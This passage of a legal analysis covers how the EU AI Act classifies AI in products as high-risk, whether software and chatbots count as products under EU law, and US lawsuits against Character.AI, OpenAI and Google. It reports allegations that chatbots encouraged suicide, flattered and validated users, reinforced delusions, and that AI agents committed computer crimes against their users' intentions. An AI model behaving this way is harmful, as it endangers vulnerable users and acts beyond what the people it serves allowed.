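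The definition also does not cover a system that performs worse over time without being modified. For example, a tool trained on older job applications may make more mistakes once candidates start writing theirs with AI, even though the software is the same. Article 72 therefore requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider actively collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life and checks whether it still complies. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a uniform template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

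Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but less time for deaths and the most serious disruptions.

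Monitoring works better for mistakes that employers can see. An employer soon notices if the hiring tool recommends someone who cannot drive a forklift, and can tell the provider. It does not notice when the tool rejects a good driver, because it never sees that person drive. To measure such errors, the provider would have to arrange for recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications without knowing the tool's decision. This check would fit naturally in the monitoring plan, but Article 72 does not specifically require it.

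## Safety components: when AI inside a product is high-risk

The hiring tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. AI in a lift or a toy enters the same category through Article 6(1), which has two conditions. An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it meets both:

- The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
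- Under that law, the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

Annex I lists laws rather than individual products. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that the list is exhaustive and that Article 6(1) does not extend those laws to new products. If none of them covers a product, the AI inside it cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1), however dangerous it is. Household products are not exempt, and AI can also be high-risk if it is added after the product is sold. For example, a lift company that sends new obstacle detection software to lifts it has already sold may be supplying a high-risk system.

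Some AI systems are themselves the regulated product. For example, a program that looks for tumours in scans can be a medical device, so its maker does not have to ask whether it is a component. Most of the difficult cases concern components.

### Intent and consequences

Under Article 3(14), a part of a product or AI system is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Only the first test depends on what the provider intends.

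The 2024 text already contained both tests but did not define a safety function. The European Parliament and Council amended it to add a definition and three paragraphs in Article 6.

| Subject | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | No definition | The intended purpose must be "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" of people or property |
| Dangerous failure | Makes a part a safety component | Same wording |
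| Convenience and similar functions | No specific rule | Not safety components if the AI serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control (Article 6(1a)), unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)) |
| Products that need outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety | No specific rule | Do not meet the third-party assessment condition (Article 6(1c)) |

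According to Recital 7 of the amendment, the definition changed because the old one left providers unsure whether their systems qualified and risked making more AI high-risk than the dangers justified. Almost anything in a lift contributes in some way to a safe ride, so without a definition of "safety function", someone could argue that software for reducing waiting times had one. Under the recital, an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

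The amendment mostly turned the Commission's existing interpretation into binding law. The Commission's draft guidelines, which quote the 2024 definition, already interpreted "safety function" in nearly the same way, and the wording of the failure test is unchanged.

It may have narrowed the category in one respect, because Article 3(14) covers property but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI system improves the efficiency of a pressure vessel in an unstaffed plant, and its failure could wreck the vessel without hurting anyone. Article 3(14) makes the system a safety component. Article 6(1a) may exclude it as mere performance optimisation, and Article 6(1b) would not reverse that exclusion. A court might treat "health and safety" as shorthand for the longer phrase in Article 3(14), but the text does not make this clear.

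Safety functions include much more than emergency stops. The European Commission also counts AI that detects worn parts before they become dangerous, keeps a machine from starting when something is wrong, or supervises another safety system. In each case, the provider's stated purpose decides whether the AI is a safety component, so the provider has considerable control over the classification.

The provider has less control over the failure test, which is judged on the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. Failures include wrong outputs, late reactions, loss of function and a gradual decline in performance. The cause may lie outside the product, such as input data in an unexpected format. But the danger must be more than theoretical and must arise in the context of the particular product.

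The AI Act defines "safety component" independently of sector laws, some of which also use the term. An AI system can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act even if the sector law does not treat it as one.

### Seven systems, from robots to toys

The table applies both tests to seven examples from the Commission's draft guidelines. A system is a safety component if it passes either test.

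| AI system | Safety function? | Dangerous failure? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area | Yes, its purpose is to prevent injury | Yes, the robot could hit someone | Yes |
| Control of lift doors, including obstacle detection | Not if its purpose is only efficient operation | Yes, the doors could injure a passenger | Yes |
| Lane assistance in a car | Not if its purpose is only a better driving experience | Yes, unexpected steering could cause a collision | Yes |
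| Optimiser for combustion in a gas boiler | No, its purpose is to save energy | Yes, if the boiler's design means that a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Depends on the boiler |
| Scheduler that adapts heating to a household's habits | No | No, if the only result is discomfort or a higher bill | No |
| Smart thermostat | Usually not | Usually not, but it depends on the design and the users | Usually not |
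| Music recommendation in a connected toy | No | No | No |

The same software can be a safety component in one product and not in another. If the boiler has a separate mechanical device that cuts off the gas whenever combustion becomes dangerous, a mistake by the optimiser may only waste fuel. If the boiler relies on the optimiser to keep combustion safe, the same mistake could poison the household. Manufacturers can therefore change the legal classification by changing the design, which gives them a sensible incentive to add independent safeguards.

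Whether the thermostat counts as a safety component can also depend on who lives in the house. A fault that turns off the heating on a January night is unpleasant for most residents but can be dangerous for someone old and frail. The European Commission says thermostats, smart door locks and child locks might qualify, particularly where children or vulnerable people use them. It expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and televisions to fall outside the definition.

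Lane assistance can qualify as a safety component even though recital 7 excludes user assistance from safety functions. Article 6(1b) separately covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and if a system that controls steering fails, it could turn the car the wrong way at motorway speed. This applies even if the manufacturer sells it as a comfort feature. If the manufacturer also advertises that it prevents accidents, it has a safety function too.

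A system that only beeps when the car drifts out of its lane is harder to classify. The manufacturer could argue that its failure endangers nobody, because a car whose system stays silent is no more dangerous than a car without one. The draft guidelines partly support this argument, because they describe endangerment as "an increase in hazard" (product law would usually call this an increase in risk). But they also count failures that let a product remain in an unsafe state or prevent a protective response. Drivers who trust the warning may also watch the road less closely, so a failed system can be more dangerous than no system. The failure test should account for this reliance, although neither the Act nor the draft guidelines explain how to measure it.

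### Products whose makers may assess themselves

A safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. Lifts clearly meet this condition, but it is less clear whether a product does when its manufacturer can choose to avoid third-party assessment. Under the EU's rules on toys, machinery and radio equipment, manufacturers may assess certain products, or certain aspects of them, themselves if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they must involve a notified body.

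Suppose a company makes an electric ride-on car for children, with an AI system that brakes before obstacles. Suppose also that toy law lets the company assess the car itself if it follows all the standards, and otherwise requires a third-party assessment. If the company follows the standards and assesses the car itself, it can argue that a third-party assessment was not "required" and so the AI is not high-risk. On that reading, a competitor that sold an identical car without following the standards would have a high-risk system.

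The European Commission rejects this reading. In its view, manufacturers can choose how to prove compliance, but not the risk class of their AI. It looks instead at whether legislators made the product subject to stricter scrutiny before sale, through either a third-party assessment or an "equivalent mechanism", including self-assessment that depends on harmonised standards. The Commission also cites recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation, under which a toy maker's choice of procedure should not affect whether the AI is high-risk.

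The main objection to a broader reading of Article 6(1) is that the text mentions only third-party assessment, not equivalent mechanisms. The Commission's guidelines cannot add words to the Act, and a recital about toys does not settle the question for other products. But the literal reading would make classification depend on the manufacturer's paperwork, even though a brake failure is equally dangerous either way.

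The July 2026 amendment strengthens the Commission's position. Recital 20 confirms that manufacturers keep the option of self-assessment under harmonised standards when a product contains a high-risk AI system. This implies that a product can contain high-risk AI even when its manufacturer may self-assess. Otherwise, legislators would have had no need to preserve that option for products with high-risk AI.

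The ride-on car's maker therefore probably has a high-risk system but may still be able to assess it internally. Article 43(3) allows this only if the maker also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems. As of early December 2026, no such set of standards exists, so the maker cannot yet use this option. It has until August 2028, when the rules for AI in products start to apply.

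Under the last sentence of the same paragraph, manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment "only because" their product includes a high-risk AI system. A toy maker might rely on this sentence if the AI standards are still missing in 2028. The sentence is compatible with the condition about AI standards if it means that the high-risk label alone does not require a notified body, but missing or incomplete standards can. Otherwise, the condition would have little effect.

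Radio equipment raised a different problem. Smart thermostats, watches and doorbells often fall under the Radio Equipment Directive because they transmit data wirelessly. Under the directive, the manufacturer may assess the product's safety itself, even without following harmonised standards, but may need a notified body for other matters, such as the use of the radio spectrum. If any third-party assessment were enough for Article 6(1), a thermostat whose failure could be dangerous could become high-risk because of its wireless connection, while an otherwise identical wired model would not.

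Article 6(1c) now prevents this. A product does not meet the condition if it needs third-party assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety". Its examples are the distribution of radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference, provided that they do not affect health and safety. The exclusion would therefore not cover interference that could disrupt a pacemaker.

As a result, radio law alone will rarely make AI high-risk, though another law in Annex I may still do so, such as the gas appliance law that also covers a connected boiler. The drawback of this solution is that a thermostat whose failure could harm a frail resident may not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight. It must still meet the safety requirements of radio law, but those were not written specifically for AI.

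### Machinery and the transfer to Section B

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so the only parts of the AI Act that now apply to it are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing and some of the final provisions. The vision system that stops a robot can therefore be high-risk without having to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

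The Commission must fill this gap by adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. It must do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's essential requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting, and they must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

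In recital 42, the European Parliament and Council justify the move by saying that the two regulations might overlap and that machinery has a specific nature. There is also a good engineering argument for it, since the safety of a robot's work area depends on fences, brakes, sensors and software together, and one assessor should examine them as a whole. Machinery makers also have a mature body of standards. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), there were about 800 harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive, and experts were checking around 670 for use under the new regulation. Where an old standard does not cover the new requirements, including those on AI, the Commission can restrict that standard's legal effect.

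The Machinery Regulation also has its own rules for AI. According to the European Parliament, it requires third-party assessment for six categories of machinery. Two of them concern AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. These rules apply from January 2027, well before the AI Act's requirements for products would have applied under the new timetable.

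Manufacturers disagree with trade unions about how clear these categories are. IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, reports that industry representatives consider the meaning of "self-evolving" unsettled. A robot's vision system may learn from millions of pictures at the factory and then never change. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning in use, this system falls outside both categories, although it could fail to recognise a worker as easily as one that keeps learning. The *Joint industry position* of several machinery associations says that the assessment procedure can affect a machine's design, especially its software, so manufacturers need to know early which procedure applies.

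The associations asked for a delay until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the regulation clarifies the AI categories. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed this in a position paper. It considers the regulation clear enough and fears that waiting for an unfinished guide would postpone outside assessment indefinitely. It also argues that notified bodies can qualify to assess machines with AI before harmonised standards exist, by showing that they have competent staff and state-of-the-art procedures and can test example systems.

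### The trade unions' forklift

ETUC also objects to the transfer of machinery to Section B. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) makes ETUC's case with the example of a warehouse forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. When a colleague suddenly appears from behind boxes, the AI does not detect anyone and the forklift does not brake, but the driver stops it just in time. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault, because the forklift kept no record of the failure.

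Under the AI Act, the forklift's maker would have had to use suitable training data, test the system's accuracy and build it to log relevant events. Ståhl and Romani argue that legislators have replaced these clear requirements with rules that the Commission still has to write. Until then, manufacturers will be able to use standards developed for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They also argue that the transfer was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work.

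The amendment supports this last argument. Its recital 37 says the AI Act's requirements complement the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", but recital 42 gives possible overlap as a reason for moving machinery out of Section A. Manufacturers could already combine the documents and risk assessments that the AI Act and product law require. Legislators also kept lifts and medical devices in Section A, although their makers must also comply with both.

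The complaint about a "two-year limbo" is less convincing. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for all products in Annex I until 2 August 2028, so the forklift's maker would have had to wait for them even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The claim that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's is also not quite right. The regulation has nothing comparable on data quality or bias, but it requires outside assessment of some machine learning systems. In that respect it is stricter than the AI Act, which has no such general rule.

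The content of the delegated acts is a more serious concern. The amendment requires them to reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, so the missing record in the forklift example should become a breach of the Machinery Regulation. But it does not require them to reflect Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. General workplace safety law still applies to forklifts, but this specific duty no longer does if the system is high-risk only as a safety component. A delay would also matter more than before, because if the Commission missed its deadline, lifts would be subject to AI requirements in August 2028 and forklifts would not.

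Ståhl and Romani also warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition clearly includes the forklift's system, because the system is meant to prevent collisions. A manufacturer that called the same system a "driver comfort" feature would still face the failure test, and could not easily deny that drivers rely on automatic brakes.

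The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that machines can also contain AI that is high-risk because of a listed use. Suppose the forklift has a second AI system that scores drivers and helps their employer decide whom to dismiss. Employment is one of the listed areas, so the AI Act's full high-risk rules would apply directly to this system from 2 December 2027, eight months before the Commission's requirements for the emergency brake have to apply.

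### A general-purpose model inside a machine

In every example so far, engineers know the host product's hazards well, such as closing doors, burning gas or a moving robot arm. The failure test depends on this knowledge. The European Commission describes the test as an assessment of the product's hazards and how much the AI system influences them. The test is harder to apply when the AI can do many things that the product's designers never listed.

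Under Article 6(1), only an AI system can be high-risk, and a model needs further components to become an AI system. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a general-purpose model to turn spoken orders into a sequence of movements. The model could be called a safety component in ordinary language, but the high-risk system would be the robot's control system, including the model. The control system's provider would have the main responsibility, rather than the laboratory that trained the model.

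Legislators evidently expected products to contain generative AI. The European Parliament and Council added a list of codes for notified bodies, with one code for generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and another for emerging technologies such as "Agentic AI". National authorities can combine these with product codes, for instance to show that a notified body is competent to assess medical devices that use generative AI.

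Whether the robot's planning system is a safety component depends on the robot's design, as with the boiler. If the model's instructions go straight to the motors, a bad plan could drive the robot into a worker, so the planning system meets the failure test. If a separate controller stops the robot whenever a person is close, regardless of the model's plan, most of the model's mistakes will only put a pallet in the wrong place. The separate controller is then a safety component, and the manufacturer can argue that the planning system is not.

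This argument depends on how complete the manufacturer's list of possible accidents is. A controller that detects people would not stop the robot if the model's plan had it stack drums of solvent beside a heater. The Machinery Regulation, as IBF Solutions quotes it, requires the risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of a machine's self-evolving behaviour. A fire started by the robot might fall outside that requirement, because nobody intended it and the manufacturer may not have foreseen it. It would be safer to treat the planning system as a safety component unless the manufacturer can show that independent safeguards cover the dangerous things the robot is physically able to do.

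To show this, the manufacturer needs information about a model that it did not train. For products in Section A, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system specifying the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. Suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt, and the amendment added fines for breaches. But Article 25 does not apply to high-risk safety components in Section B products, and the delegated acts on machinery do not have to reflect it. The robot's manufacturer must therefore rely on its own contract with the laboratory and on the documentation required by the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. A company that builds the same model into a medical device has a stronger legal position because Article 25(4) applies.

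The need for a host product also leads to odd results when the danger comes from what a model says. A talking doll that encouraged a child to stop eating would endanger the child's health, so the AI that generates its conversation could meet the failure test, unlike a music recommender. That AI would be high-risk if toy law also required the stricter assessment for the doll. If the child had the same conversation with the same model in an ordinary chatbot app, Article 6(1) would not apply, because no law in Annex I covers the app.

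## Whether software, chatbots and AI models count as products

Article 6(1) of the AI Act doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot app, but the app may still be a product under other laws. If it is, the company behind it may be barred from selling it unless it is safe, and may have to compensate injured users even if the company was not careless. If the app is a service or a form of speech, an injured user usually has to prove carelessness and may have no claim at all.

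### What each law covers

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation covers "any item" that a business supplies to consumers. The definition does not mention software, although the regulation uses that word to define an online interface. Some of the duties suit physical goods better than software. A manufacturer has to put a batch or serial number on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document, and consumers can't return a recalled chatbot that runs on a company's servers.

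Other parts of the text support counting software as a product. Article 6 requires an assessor to consider "non-embedded items", which include apps, so an item need not be a solid object. The definition also covers items supplied while providing a service. The Commission's view that apps and chatbots are products is therefore probably right, though it does not bind the courts. If it is right, consumer chatbots have had to meet the general safety requirement since December 2024.

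The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, settles the question for compensation claims by expressly including software in its definition of a product. The 1985 directive it replaces covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers argued for decades about whether a program was a movable good. Under recital 13 of the new directive, software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. The recital counts AI systems as software and treats their providers as manufacturers. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones.

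The AI Act applies to AI systems and does not require an item, a consumer or a sale. A hosted chatbot easily meets its definition of an AI system. A general-purpose model alone does not, because recital 97 treats models as essential components of AI systems rather than as systems. Nannini and colleagues point out that general-purpose models are the only models the Act regulates separately. A model that can only find tumours in scans therefore has no legal status of its own under the Act until someone builds it into a system.

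| Law | What must exist | Stand-alone software | General-purpose model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | An item for consumers, or one they are likely to use | Probably covered | Rarely covered, since few consumers use a bare model |
| Product Liability Directive | A movable good, electricity, a digital manufacturing file or software | Covered | Probably covered, as software or as a component |
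| AI Act, high-risk rules | An AI system with a high-risk role or use | Covered if it is such a system | Not covered |
| AI Act, Chapter V | A general-purpose AI model | Not covered as such | Covered |

The Product Liability Directive does not mention models, but a court would probably apply it to a model that a laboratory supplies commercially, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that result from training, do nothing until other software runs them, but many program libraries are also useless alone. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

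### Unsafe and defective

Regulators decide whether a product is unsafe, and courts decide whether it is defective when an injured person claims compensation. Suppose a talking doll encourages children to stop eating. A market surveillance authority can find the doll dangerous before any child falls ill. It considers the risk from every doll of that model and can order the company to withdraw them all. A court hearing a compensation claim considers what happened to one child. The family must show that the doll was defective and that the defect harmed the child, but need not show that the company was careless.

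The two findings can therefore differ. If the authority acts before anyone is harmed, the doll is dangerous but nobody has a claim. If a child becomes ill, the court can find the doll defective even if it passed every test and the company has the certificates.

Under Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, so an unusually trusting user cannot raise the standard and a sceptical one does not lower it. The court considers all the circumstances, and several of the factors that the directive lists are important for AI:

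- **Continued learning.** The court considers the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.
- **Foreseeable use.** This includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.
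- **Control after sale.** The court normally judges a product as it was when it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of it, for instance through updates, the relevant moment is when that control ends.
- **The users' needs.** A companion app for lonely teenagers has to meet the needs of lonely teenagers.

Under recital 31, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong. But a safer new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. Otherwise, every improvement to a chatbot would help people suing over the previous version.

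Software also makes it more important whether claimants must prove a fault in the particular product they used. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat every pacemaker in a series with an abnormally high risk of failure as defective, without proof that the particular patient's device had the fault. All users of one version of a chatbot share the same model, so a flaw that researchers demonstrate in tests might support claims by many of them. Each would still have to link the flaw to their own injury, which is difficult because conversations differ.

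The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Recital 24 excludes discrimination and purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has no claim under the directive. Many of the uses on the AI Act's high-risk list mainly risk causing harm that the directive does not cover. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

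### When a breach of safety rules proves a defect

Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, explain that a breach of the safety requirements for high-risk AI in the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation "directly informs" a court's assessment of defectiveness. The court considers safety requirements among other circumstances, including recalls and other interventions by authorities. Under Article 10, it must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm that occurred. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

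Suppose a lift's AI fails to detect a passenger and the doors break her arm. If she shows that the company never tested the system's accuracy as the AI Act required, the court would presume a defect. The court would not do so if the company's only breach was naming the wrong standard in its declaration of conformity, because the rule on declarations is not meant to prevent such injuries.

The Product Liability Directive starts to apply in December 2026, but the AI Act's requirements for AI in lifts do not apply until August 2028. A passenger injured in a lift in 2027 could therefore rely on lift law but not on a breach of the AI Act's accuracy rules.

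Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If a chatbot insisted that it was a human therapist and its user came to harm, the user could argue that this rule protects against dangerous reliance. The provider could reply that the rule protects people from deception rather than injury, and a court could accept either view.

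The directive also helps claimants who cannot explain how an AI system works. The court must presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.

### Information is not a product

The exclusion of information from the definition of a product could matter more for chatbots than all these rules. Recital 13 sets out this exclusion and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The Court of Justice had already taken a similar position in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), holding that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said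 minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

A chatbot that gave the same advice could cause the same injury, and its provider would certainly cite the case. But the comparison is imperfect, because the newspaper was paper that worked as it should and carried somebody's text, while a chatbot is software whose function is to produce the text. Hospital software that calculates doses of medicine also produces only information, yet it would surely be defective if it regularly recommended ten times the right dose. The directive is better read as covering a flaw in how a chatbot generates answers, but the wording leaves room for a court to disagree.

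### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

American courts have begun to deal with this problem in suits over suicides and other deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others, for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

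The company argued that product liability law did not apply to its app because the app was a service. It also argued that software is not a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Its broadest defence was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all the claims. In its motion, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case to unsuccessful suits over songs, films and video games.

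In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. Florida law does not define "product", and the legal summary that its courts follow gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. One court rejected a mother's product claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that its design had distracted a driver. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed.

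Garcia complained about the app's content, specifically sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Her design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. It reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

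This distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's replies. It works less well for the stutter, which is both a design choice and part of what the chatbot expresses. Design and content are hard to separate in a language model because nobody composes its replies the way a writer composes a video game villain's lines. The replies result from training, instructions and the user's messages. If training counts as design, lawyers can trace nearly every harmful reply to a design choice, and little remains of the exception for ideas. Treating the replies as ideas would instead limit product law to features such as buttons and filters, and exclude much of what makes a chatbot dangerous.

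On free speech, the court accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. It drew on a concurring opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to AI. The court said only that it was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage.

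In this ruling, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let her other claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

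Commentators disagree about how important the case is. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as extending to AI an approach that courts had developed for social media, which looks at a platform's functions and design. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope". Goldman's caution is reasonable, because proving that a missing age check caused a death is much harder than alleging it.

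### The suits against OpenAI and Google

Garcia sued the maker of an entertainment app. The later suits against OpenAI better test whether a general-purpose assistant is a product, because people also use ChatGPT for homework, tax questions and computer code. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, as MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

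The plaintiffs in the consolidated California suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. They blame it for reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and telling people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The suits concern GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and the joint proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The title reflects the plaintiffs' legal theory and does not mean the court has accepted it. The Tech Justice Law Project helped file four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expects them to join the others, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

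A related suit in federal court alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users. It concerns a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because a similar one was pending in a state court. The judge refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That decision was about which court should proceed, so it does little to settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

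The companies' defences are of roughly the same kinds as in *Garcia*, with more emphasis on the user's own conduct. The father of a man who died by suicide after using Google's assistant Gemini is suing the company. Google argued in a May 2026 motion that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's report *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

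Variable behaviour alone does not usually take something outside product law. A car's brakes perform differently on every road, and engineers still measure whether they stop the car within a safe distance. Google has a point, because a court can't examine every answer Gemini might give in the way it can examine a broken ladder. But a court could ask how often an assistant encourages suicide in realistic test conversations, and whether a reasonable design change would have made this rarer.

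The widow of a victim of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, which she rejects (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

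In another case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blamed the death at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, because its terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures. American product law generally allows misuse as a defence, but a weak one if the manufacturer should have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not expect teenagers to confide in its chatbot, or distressed users to rephrase a question after a refusal.

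The Product Liability Directive would treat the two cases differently. A court could reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but it could not reduce compensation on the ground that a third party, such as a gunman, had also contributed to the harm. The widow would still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT was one of the causes, and it would be difficult to prove that the gunman would not have attacked without it.

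The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress from US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Such a law could establish that a chatbot is a product, but courts would still have to decide when a chatbot is defective and how far the First Amendment limits liability.

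### The state attorneys general

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Two of the suit's ten counts are for product liability, and these are the most consequential, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The others are four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

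Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, and AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

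The eight states rely on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Their deception claims largely avoid the dispute over product status, because a company can mislead customers about a service as easily as about a product. For these claims, the states must show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. In this context, "safe" means roughly what an ordinary parent would understand by it, which may be stricter than an engineer's idea of acceptable risk.

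Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The second point would be a sensible answer to a claim that ChatGPT is defective, since product law accepts some risk, but it is a weaker answer to a claim that OpenAI told parents more than it could justify.

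A deception claim is also limited because a company could in principle address it by advertising more modestly, without making its chatbot any safer. The product counts in Florida's suit challenge the design itself, so they could have more effect on how companies build assistants, even though they are harder to win.

### Who carries the duties when a model becomes part of a system

OpenAI is responsible for both ChatGPT and the models behind it, but many AI systems combine the work of several companies. The company that develops the model then has duties only for the model, and the provider of any high-risk system built on it has the product-style duties.

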